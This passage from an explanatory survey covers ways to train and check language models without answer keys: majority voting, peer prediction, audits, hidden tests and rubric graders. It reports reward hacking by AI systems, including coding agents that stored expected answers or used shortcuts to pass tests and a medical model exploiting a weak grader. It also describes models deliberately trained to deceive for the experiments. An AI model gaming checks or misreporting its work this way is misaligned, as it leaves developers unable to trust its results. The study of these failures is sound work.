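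Real networks are more complicated, because changing the probability of one answer also changes the others. When training lowers the probability of the unpopular answers, it can also lower that of one of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used the measurements to simulate each question's training 2,000 times.

The researchers checked the predictions on 500 multiple-choice questions for each of three models, with ten options per question. Most runs trained a model on one question until one answer letter reached a probability of 95%. The forecasts of whether the initial leader would win had Brier scores between 0.117 and 0.159. These scores were 0.057 to 0.084 better than those of a statistical model that used only the starting probabilities, even though the researchers had fitted that model to the actual results. In a test that continued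 training for 300 steps, the winning answer did not change on any of the 1,792 settled questions.

These forecasts predict only which answer will win, and checking whether that answer is right still requires the answer key. For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. A developer could use the forecasts to find questions with close votes and have people label them before training begins, but this would miss wrong answers with large leads.

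Other questions in the training set affect the result here too. When the researchers trained 64 questions together, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. They don't report whether training the questions together helped the right answers. The experiments covered only single-letter answers, so the forecasts may not work for problems that need long reasoning.

### Safeguards against wrong majorities

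Several safeguards make training more cautious when the vote is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only if the consensus is strong, and otherwise using penalties to rule out poor answers. With a strict threshold, the 45% answer would earn no reward. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, object that a vote keeps only the winner and discards all other information, including how close another answer came.

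Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make smaller updates to the model on questions where a different sample of responses could have changed the result of the vote. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It addresses unlucky samples, but not questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues call that bias "generally unidentifiable without external supervision".

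Sampling more responses reduces the role of luck, which can even make the majority vote less accurate. On the question where each response has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 45% chance of giving the most common wrong one, the right answer wins the vote about 41% of the time with 16 responses but only about 4% of the time with 1,000.

Another approach is to discourage the model from agreeing with itself too easily. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by majority vote. Its answers came to agree with one another much faster than under training on correct answers, but its accuracy leveled off after about 125 steps. The researchers gave less weight to questions that drew very few different answers and also used the model's confidence in the voting. With these changes, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 51.6%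 to between 53% and 54%. Training on the correct answers gave 78.7%, but that figure is inflated because the model trained on the test questions and could memorize their answers.

Zhang and colleagues look at the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their reward is higher when each stage of the reasoning makes the model's final answer more likely than the answers its other responses reached. On one set of general-knowledge questions, 82% of the stages in correct responses favored the final answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. The reward should catch a response that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0. In practice, it improved on majority voting by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on the set of 500 mathematics problems across three models. It also can't catch a mistake when every stage of the reasoning favors the wrong answer.

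*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from outside the model by giving more weight to answers that a software tool has verified, so a correct minority answer can win over a more common wrong one. This is the most promising safeguard against a confident wrong majority, but it works only where a tool can check the answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rewards become easier to exploit, and more exposed to correlated errors, as they rely less on independent evidence.

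### When self-agreement matches the truth

Majority-vote self-training rewards a model for giving its most common answer, so the reward rises as the model gives that answer more consistently. The most common answer can be right even if most responses are wrong. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten different wrong answers, the right answer gets 30% of the votes and each wrong answer gets 7%. This often happens in mathematics because slips lead to many different results. But a misconception leads to the same wrong answer repeatedly, and that answer can win the vote.

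Suppose a model's most common answers are wrong on the same 80 of 1,000 questions as the grader in the first section. If training only made the model give those answers every time, it would be right on only 92% of the questions, like the answerer that copied the grader. If the 80 errors were unrelated, training on the other 920 questions might correct some of them. If they came from a shared tendency, such as repeating what most people believe, training would be more likely to strengthen it. A vote among different models would then help only if they did not share that tendency.

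## Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a model's answer by how much it helps someone predict what other models will say. Nobody has to know the right answer or judge whether an answer is good. In a vote among the models, by contrast, an unusual answer gets no credit even if it is right. Economists developed peer prediction for surveys and product reviews, and in January 2026 Qiu, Carroll and Allen applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

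### Paying guests for honest reviews

Suppose seven in eight guests enjoy their stay at a hotel. A guest who had a bad stay suspects a problem, but still thinks there is a 70% chance that the next guest will report a good one. A guest who had a good stay puts that chance at 90%. If a website paid guests for agreeing with each other, the unhappy guest would expect to earn more by reporting a good stay.

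*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed treating each report as a forecast of the next one. On a website where guests rate their stays, for example, a report of "bad" might count as a 70% forecast that the next guest will report a good stay, and "good" as a 90% forecast. The website scores this forecast against the next guest's report with a proper scoring rule. Under the log score, a guest who had a bad stay averages −0.61 for reporting honestly and −0.76 for lying. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means that no guest can gain by lying while the others are honest. But the website has to know the 70% and 90% figures in advance.

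Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed that requirement by also asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted:

information score = log(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and a second score rewards accurate predictions.

A puzzle from a talk by Qiu and colleagues shows why this can help a minority that is right. It asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, rather than the obvious 3, because going around the larger circle adds a rotation. The question appeared on the SAT, a US college admissions test, in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong.

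Suppose 30% of people answer 4 and 70% answer 3, but the average predictions were 15% and 84%. The answer 4 scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, while 3 scores ln(0.70/0.84) = −0.18, even though 3 would win a majority vote. The average prediction for 4 is low because people who miss the trick expect hardly anyone to answer 4, and people who know it can predict that others will miss it.

### Source, target and expert

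In the 2026 method, several language models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, makes predictions about their answers. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

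If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.60, the source earns ln(0.60/0.25) = 0.88. If it lowers the probability to 0.10, the source loses 0.92. Each participant acts as both source and target for all the others. A developer can use several experts.

The expert's prompt includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so the expert can learn how they usually respond. The expert never has to solve the new question. A program gives it the target's actual response, typically 300 to 1,000 words including the reasoning, and records the probability the expert assigns to that text.

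A persuasive falsehood leads the expert to expect the wrong answer from the target, so the source loses points. The method should also discourage models from answering 0 to everything, as Rahman and colleagues saw one do after majority-vote training. If every participant always answered 0, the expert would expect a 0 before reading the source's answer, so the source would get almost no points for giving it.

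### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all the participants and experts have the same prior, meaning that before seeing any answers, they agree on how likely each combination of the participants' private answers is. An honest participant reports its private answer, while a deceptive one changes it according to some rule. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone being honest is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

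The proof rests on the fact that an honest source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Changing the source's answer can't add information about the target's. Suppose two participants each answer "yes" half the time and agree on 80% of questions. An honest source averages 0.19 points, and one that always says "yes" averages 0. A source that reverses its answers, while the expert treats them as honest, averages −0.64.

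The second theorem allows the priors to differ, provided that they all come from the same population and their differences are bounded. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than a small amount ε by lying alone, as long as the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16*K*/ε) × log(*K*/ε + *A*/δ)

*A* is the number of possible answers, and *K* measures how strongly the answers can depend on one another and how far the priors can differ. With four possible answers, *K* = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this theorem has little bearing on it.

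Both theorems concern a participant that lies while the others stay honest. They don't show that training will lead a group to honesty, and Qiu and colleagues note that the theorems leave out collusion. In both, honesty means reporting one's private answer, whether or not it is true.

Participants may also have no reason to share information that only they have. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues explain that a participant earns nothing by revealing information unrelated to anyone else's answer. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one with a given piece of information. This should also make collusion harder, but they call it a heuristic for both problems and say they are not satisfied with it.

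### Other equilibria

Honesty is rarely the only equilibrium in peer prediction. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that dishonest equilibria often pay more than honesty in the original method. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, adjusted that method so that honesty pays the most when there are only two possible reports.

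Reversed answers are harder to rule out when the scheme doesn't know the prior. If every participant swaps "yes" and "no" and the expert learns this, their answers are as informative as before, and the average in the earlier example is again 0.19. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) argues that people are unlikely to do this, because it takes a lot of coordination and gains them nothing. Copies of one model can more easily end up reversed together, because a single training update changes them all.

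The members of a group can also all give the same answer to every question. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) can't eliminate this equilibrium, but its market pays almost everyone nothing when it occurs. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score with a similar effect for models that judge another model's answers. It also keeps the judges' behavior close to an honest starting point, which assumes that a developer has one.

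In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested Prelec's method as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. A model read a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it, then wrote 64 responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". Each response's reward was its truth serum score, calculated within the group of 64.

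For SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers reduced these changes about as much. But the test had only 100 questions, and the researchers ran each setup once. Of four other models, only one improved clearly on this test, and only with one of the two prompts. The researchers had used the correct answers to pick which version of that model to keep.

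The researchers had to pick by hand because later training made the model give the same answer with and without the user's opinion, which counts as perfect resistance to pressure. SmolLM3 also collapsed onto a single answer when they removed the reward for accurate predictions, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Once all 64 responses agree and predict that agreement with certainty, they all score zero, so the reward provides no training signal to change them.

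Stronger guarantees didn't lead to better training. Mytsyk and colleagues tried two versions of a "robust" truth serum, which makes honesty an equilibrium even in very small groups, and neither clearly reduced sycophancy. A third method with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as Prelec's. The researchers suspect that rewarding rarer answers more highly is what matters. However, the robust scores were also noisier, which could explain the failures.

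### Tests against deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues first damaged the honesty of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To try to restore its honesty, they collected answers from four participants based on the same model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. They formed 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

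This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The training had little effect on a model that hadn't learned to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can undo deception when most participants are honest, but not that it can teach a model facts its peers don't know.

In their evaluation experiments, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. When an ordinary judge faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, its scores predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert too weak to solve the question relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer does more damage to the expert's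 prediction and to the source's score. They saw the same trend with the reading model that training on approval had made misleading in Wen and colleagues' 2024 study.

Detecting deception isn't the same as detecting errors. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

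| Parameters in expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score tends to have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong label. That doesn't explain the negative correlations, which mean wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. They recommend testing several experts on a few questions with known answers and keeping the best, so in practice the method still needs some labels.

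The results also depended on the subject. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across categories of mathematics questions, but at −0.56 for general knowledge. The negative correlation is worrying because common misconceptions are most likely to matter in general knowledge.

The mix of participants can also matter. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Similarity to the majority can't fully explain these results, because the method also worked in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models.

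### Honest answers that are wrong

The post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained on a large amount of church text. If someone asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes around the Sun, the chatbot can honestly answer "no", because that is what it believes. If all the participants learned from the same texts, their answers would also predict one another well.

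The same problem would arise if the target believed that bats are blind. Suppose the expert gives the answer "blind" a probability of 50% before reading the source's answer. If the source also answers "blind", the expert might raise this to 90%, and the source would gain 0.59 points. If the source answers that bats can see, the expert might lower it to 30%, and the source would lose 0.51 points. The source would therefore score 1.10 points lower for the true answer than for the false one.

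A source that knows the truth could do better by adding that many people think bats are blind. This would help the expert predict the target's mistake, as knowing the trick helps with the circle puzzle. But saying "blind" may help the expert just as much. If every participant believes that bats are blind, none of them can give the fuller answer.

Peer prediction penalizes errors that participants make separately, because the other participants will usually be right on those questions. But if all the participants share the 80 errors of the grader in the first section, it will tend to favor the wrong answer on all 80. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their truth serum reward pushes a model towards the answer its own knowledge supports, and would preserve an error if that knowledge were wrong. The reward can therefore reduce a model's tendency to please users without correcting its mistaken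 beliefs.

Varied participants are the main defense against shared errors, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured 0.39 in another group, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

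*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. This gives about 3.5 for the group of ten and 2.2 for the group of nine. At a correlation of 0.39, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including ones from different providers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They used probes to read the models' judgments from their activations. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both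 accepted were false.

Using repeated runs of one model makes the problem worse, because a misconception can appear in every run, as in majority-vote self-training. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) develops a scheme of this kind, which avoids the need to find other participants.

Qiu and colleagues suggest adding people to the group, which would help with errors that people don't share. Another option is to replace the target's answer with information from outside the group. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports an attempt to score responses by how much they helped a separate model predict material such as web search results. The scores did not correlate with LMArena ratings, and different predictor models gave inconsistent scores. The ratings measure people's preferences, so the missing correlation doesn't rule out a link to truth. The inconsistency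 is a more basic problem. The researchers suspect that accidental patterns in the wording outweighed any useful information.

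## Held-out verification and random audits

Peer prediction can't expose an error that every model in the group makes. That takes information from outside the group, such as an expert's investigation or a much longer set of tests. Developers usually can't afford to run these checks on every answer during training, so they train with a cheaper grader, but they can run the checks on some answers.

A held-out verifier is a check left out of the training score. An audit is a resource-intensive check that determines whether a particular answer is correct. Both can find accepted errors, which are wrong answers that the grader passes.

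A developer can use the results of these checks as a measurement and keep them out of training, as Kenton and colleagues did with the reference answers to their mathematics problems. The developer can instead train on the results, so that accepted errors stop earning rewards. This improves the model directly but makes the checks less reliable as a measurement, because the model can learn to pass any check it is rewarded for passing.

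### What the training record can't show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, asked whether a developer could manage without any outside check. They consider a grader that passes every correct answer and perhaps some wrong ones. The developer keeps a complete record of training, including every question, answer and grade, and the model's weights at every step. They prove three limits on what a program can do with this record alone:

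- It can't detect accepted errors. Any alarm goes off just as often when there are none as when there are some.
- It can't identify them. Even if the program knows that some accepted answers are wrong, it can't guarantee a better than even chance of judging any particular one correctly.
- It can't safely remove them. No automatic adjustment to training can guarantee fewer accepted errors without making correct answers rarer.

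The proof compares situations that would produce the same record. Suppose two programs, A and B, both pass the grader's tests:

| Which programs really work | Grade for A | Grade for B | What training should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | pass | pass | keep both |
| Only A | pass | pass | make B rarer |
| Only B | pass | pass | make A rarer |

If we run the same training in all three situations, with the same starting model and the same random choices, the first answers and their grades will be identical, so the first update to the model will be too. The same holds for every later step, so more training only adds grades that are identical in all three situations. An alarm that goes off when only A works will also go off when both work. An adjustment that makes B rarer removes errors if only A works, but removes correct answers if only B does.

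Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, but this precaution has the same limit. It restricts how much the model changes without ensuring that the changes are improvements. Moya and colleagues give an example in which such a penalty pulls a model back towards the wrong answer after it has come to favor the right one more strongly than a reference model does.

The grader with 80 errors in the first section also rejects some correct answers, which the proof assumes never happens. Dropping that assumption only increases the number of situations that could produce the same record, so the limits still hold.

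A monitor with some knowledge of the subject can do better, because it might detect that program B crashes on an empty list. The proof doesn't rule this out. But that knowledge is itself an outside check, and someone has to test how reliable it is.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues then show how audits can supply the missing information. Each training step works as follows:

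1. The model answers some questions, and the grader accepts or rejects each answer.
2. A random draw picks some of the accepted answers for an audit. As with the counterfactual oracle, the draw comes after the model has answered.
3. From the errors that the audits find, a program estimates which change to the model's weights would make accepted errors more common.
4. The program removes the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then subtracts the rest from the ordinary training update.

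The fourth step is meant to protect correct answers. If the share of accepted answers stays the same while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common. This holds exactly only when training steps are tiny and estimates are perfect, so the researchers also tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters.

The task was a puzzle whose grader checked only part of each answer, and every question came with a misleading hint that would pass that check. The model had already learned to sometimes solve the puzzle and sometimes copy the hint.

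| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Grader alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Grader, with every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Grader, with half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Grader, with a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The grader's score is almost the same in the last four rows, although the model is nearly always wrong in one of them and nearly always right in the other three. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all.

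The fourth step was optional. Without it, the model still ended up 98.4% correct with full audits and 96.1% correct with a quarter of the audits, but it learned more slowly. After five of the 20 training rounds with full audits, it was about 66% correct without the step and 85% correct with it.

This was an easy case for audits. The audits were always correct, and more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so most early audits found an error. If only 2% had been wrong, 72 audits would have found one or two errors on average, and none 23% of the time.

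Auditing only accepted answers can't identify correct answers that the grader rejects. For the grader with 80 errors, each false answer it accepts is paired with a true answer it rejects. If audits remove the reward for the false answer, both answers earn nothing, and training doesn't favor the true one. The developer would also need to audit some rejected answers.

### How many audits are enough?

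If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, a random audit has a 98% chance of picking a correct one. The chance that 100 audits find no errors is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 300 audits it is 0.2%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random audits find nothing wrong, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 audits and 1% after 300.

Very small samples provide almost no information about the error rate. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that finding no errors among four accepted programs is consistent with an error rate as high as 60%.

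Random audits can distinguish between the two answerers from the first section. The grader accepts every answer from the one that copies it, including the 8% that are wrong, but accepts no wrong answers from the truthful one. Auditing 36 of the copier's answers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whereas collecting more grades from the same grader would never reveal any. Those 36 audits would find only about three of the copier's 80 errors, so measuring the rate of accepted errors takes far fewer audits than finding them all.

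This makes it harder to use audits for correction. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, and the developer audits 5% of accepted answers at random. If a caught error simply loses its point, accepted errors still earn 0.95 points on average, because most of them escape. To make up for this, the developer can count each caught error 20 times, since it stands for about 20 errors of which only one was audited. A caught error then scores 1 − 20 = −19, and the average for accepted errors is

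0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0

Correct answers still earn 1 point, so on average the scores are the same as if the developer had audited everything. But they are much noisier, because an accepted error scores 1 if nobody audits it and −19 if someone does, instead of always scoring 0. In a batch of 1,000 accepted answers with 20 errors, the audits catch one error on average, but 36% of the time they catch none and all 20 errors earn the full point.

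Moya and colleagues also use this weighting, but it had no effect on their language-model results. Every accepted answer in a run had the same chance of being audited, and the researchers rescaled each correction to be at least as large as the ordinary training update, which cancels the weighting. A quarter as many audits therefore still produced a full-strength correction, as long as they found some errors.

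In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the noise can reduce accuracy. They trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass without solving, and audited 28% of the accepted answers. Weighting the caught errors reduced accepted errors, but the model ended up 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on new puzzles than one trained with a more selective method and the same audit budget. Auditing every accepted answer came within about two points of the selective method. Since the weighted scores were meant to imitate a full audit, this suggests that the noise caused the loss in accuracy.

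The standard GRPO algorithm, which divides by the spread of scores within each group, adds to the problem. One enormous penalty makes every other answer in the group look good by comparison, including errors that nobody caught.

### Which answers to audit

The selective method relies on the way GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question, and the grader awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If an accepted error is the only pass, its reward is 0.94 above the average. If 12 of the 16 answers pass, its reward is only 0.25 above. Training therefore reinforces an accepted error most strongly when few other answers pass, so Li, Wang and colleagues audit the groups with the fewest passes first.

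The size of the penalty also matters. Take a group with 4 accepted errors and 12 failures, in which audits catch all four errors:

| Score for a caught error | Group average | Errors, relative to average | Failures, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no audit) | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Treating the errors as ordinary failures only stops training from reinforcing them, whereas scoring them −1 makes training discourage them exactly as strongly as it would otherwise have reinforced them.

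On programming problems, this combination reduced accepted errors to almost zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. The researchers then kept the same penalty and budget rule but picked single answers at random. With these random audits, 46–56% of the model's answers were still accepted errors late in training, after about twice as many checks. About a quarter of the answers were accepted errors when the audits began, so these tests don't show how well the method would find rare ones.

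Audits can't correct a mistake the model always makes, whichever answers they check. If all 16 answers to a question repeat one misconception and audits catch every one, the answers all get the same penalty. None scores above or below average, so the model learns nothing from that question. The model has to give the right answer occasionally before audits can make it more common.

Some accepted errors also do more harm than others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong one. After training, 2.5% of accepted answers were wrong when every problem had its own wrong answer, compared with 16.0% when all 64 problems shared the same one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

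The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. If the grader accepts a particular wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 teaches the model to avoid it, but if the grader accepts it on every problem, nothing teaches the model to avoid it. The shared wrong answer made up between 2% and 56% of accepted answers across ten runs, and whether training increased or decreased accepted errors overall depended on the size of the training steps. Still, two repairs to the grader that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. A developer should therefore prioritize wrong answers that the model already gives on many questions.

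A developer can look for these before training starts. Zhang had an untrained model write 16 programs for each of several hundred short programming tasks, then ran those that passed the usual tests through a much larger set. The share that failed the larger set predicted well where training later rewarded errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also measured, before any training, how far several weakened graders were from the truth, and those measurements predicted which of four patterns each training run would follow.

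Finding a grader's flaws is not enough to predict how much harm they will do in training. Zhang trained some models with the usual tests, about three per task, and others with a larger set, about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the models trained with the larger set were only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks. The usual tests had rewarded errors that the models were already making, and the share of those errors did not grow. The models were small and the runs were short, so a larger model trained for longer might find more flaws to exploit.

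### Hidden tests for programs

Programming suits held-out checks because a developer can hide some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, gave 154 hard problems to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It hid a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten, and let the agents see the rest.

In 14 of the 462 attempts, a program passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The researchers read these programs and judged that seven were cheating, for example by storing the expected answers instead of computing them. Another three used shortcuts that didn't solve the whole problem. The remaining four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

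Gabor and colleagues count the honest attempts as false alarms because they were looking for cheating. But these attempts are useful discoveries for a developer who wants to know whether the programs work. Some of the other results are harder to interpret, since five of the seven cheating programs came from a set of nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers.

The hidden tests caught only half of the six shortcut programs that had passed the visible ones. The other three, all from Anthropic's agent, passed every hidden test too. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. They work well against a program that has memorized the visible answers, but not against one that fails only on inputs the collection rarely or never includes. A program that fails 5% of the tests in a collection has a 60% chance of passing ten drawn at random.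 If it passes the whole collection, hiding more of those tests won't help, and the developer needs tests from another source or someone to read the code.

Language models did well at reviewing the code. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating or shortcuts by the OpenAI and Anthropic agents. But there were only 12 known cases across all the problems, and the researchers had only spot-checked the programs that no check had flagged. Other researchers have had less success with larger programs. The agents also weren't trained against this judge, so the result doesn't show that it would stay reliable if they were.

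A stricter check can also be wrong. Zhang's training runs rewarded 2,821 programs that passed the usual tests but failed a larger set. Zhang checked all of them against written rules and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong. In other cases the larger set rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, expected a different convention or ran out of time. The first estimate was 68.84%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

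When errors are rare, even a very accurate audit will produce many false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accepted answers are wrong, and an audit catches every error but fails 2% of correct answers. Auditing all 10,000 would fail the 200 wrong answers and 196 correct ones. If the developer audited 5% of answers and weighted each failure by 20, correct answers that failed would score −19, the same as wrong ones.

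### A medical model that peaked at step 200

Open-ended answers have no test suite, so developers often score them with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions. One run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

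Both models were tested every 50 steps on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training never used these scores. The model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200, when it scored 0.2925, then fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.3190 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

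The weak grader's own scores kept rising until the end, so they gave no reason to stop at step 200. Many of the later gains came from criteria the answers only partly met, or from points the grader wrongly assumed an answer was making. The researchers had three frontier models check the criteria the weak grader had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Each setting had only one training run, but two larger models trained with the weak grader showed the same rise.

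Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. Across four runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the three-model panel's scores, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out guarantees but not useful signs. The measure also draws on the model's own understanding of the rubric, which grades alone don't contain.

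### Choosing models with a held-out check

A developer who sees the HealthBench scores will probably release the version from step 200. That is a sensible use of the check, but the check is no longer purely a measurement once its scores influence which model people get.

Choosing the model version that scores best on hidden questions can overstate its accuracy, because some of its score may be luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 500 hidden questions, and every version is really 80% accurate. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 83.3% on average, and the best of 100 about 84.5%. The top-scoring version is no better than the rest, so its score will fall back to about 80% on new questions. Versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, which makes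 the effect smaller. The developer can avoid it by reserving another set of questions for a single final test.

Fresh questions don't help if the check consistently misses the same kind of error. Suppose one version of the AI answers 90% of questions correctly and makes errors that the check misses on 1%, so it scores 91%. A second version answers only 85% correctly but makes errors of that kind on 8%, so it scores 93%. The developer will pick the second version, although it is less accurate, and it will probably score higher again on new questions from the same source.

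Using a check to choose between models makes it less reliable, but far more slowly than training on it does. Picking one of 20 versions conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about what the check rewards, while training on 5,000 pass-or-fail results can convey up to 5,000 bits. The total from choosing models grows, however, if the developer repeatedly looks at the scores, changes the training setup and tries again.

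The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the distinction with a search for a French speaker. If someone asks strangers to translate a French phrase, whoever succeeds probably speaks French. Training on a check is like putting up a poster beforehand that offers £1,000,000 for saying a particular phrase in French. People will look the phrase up, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else.

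The post also accepts that using a check to select models can't achieve much if good models are rare. If 1% of candidates are good and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of those that pass will be good. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful held out, and that the held-out checks determine how well a developer can measure the result. With random audits, a developer can do both by using half of the audited answers to correct the score and keeping the other half only for measurement. This protects the measurement if the model memorizes particular audited answers, but not if it learns the auditor's blind spots, which affect both halves.

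### When the reference is another panel

The outside checks on the medical model also relied on AI graders. GPT-4.1 scored the HealthBench answers, and the panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth, and they don't rule out that it shares errors with the training graders.

Each grader was scored on how well it agreed with medical experts on about 3,200 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 and the strong training grader scored 80.2, so by this measure the panel was no closer to the experts than the grader it was checking. The weak grader scored 76.3. Experts disagree with one another about as often as the panel disagreed with them, so scores near 80 may be close to the best possible.

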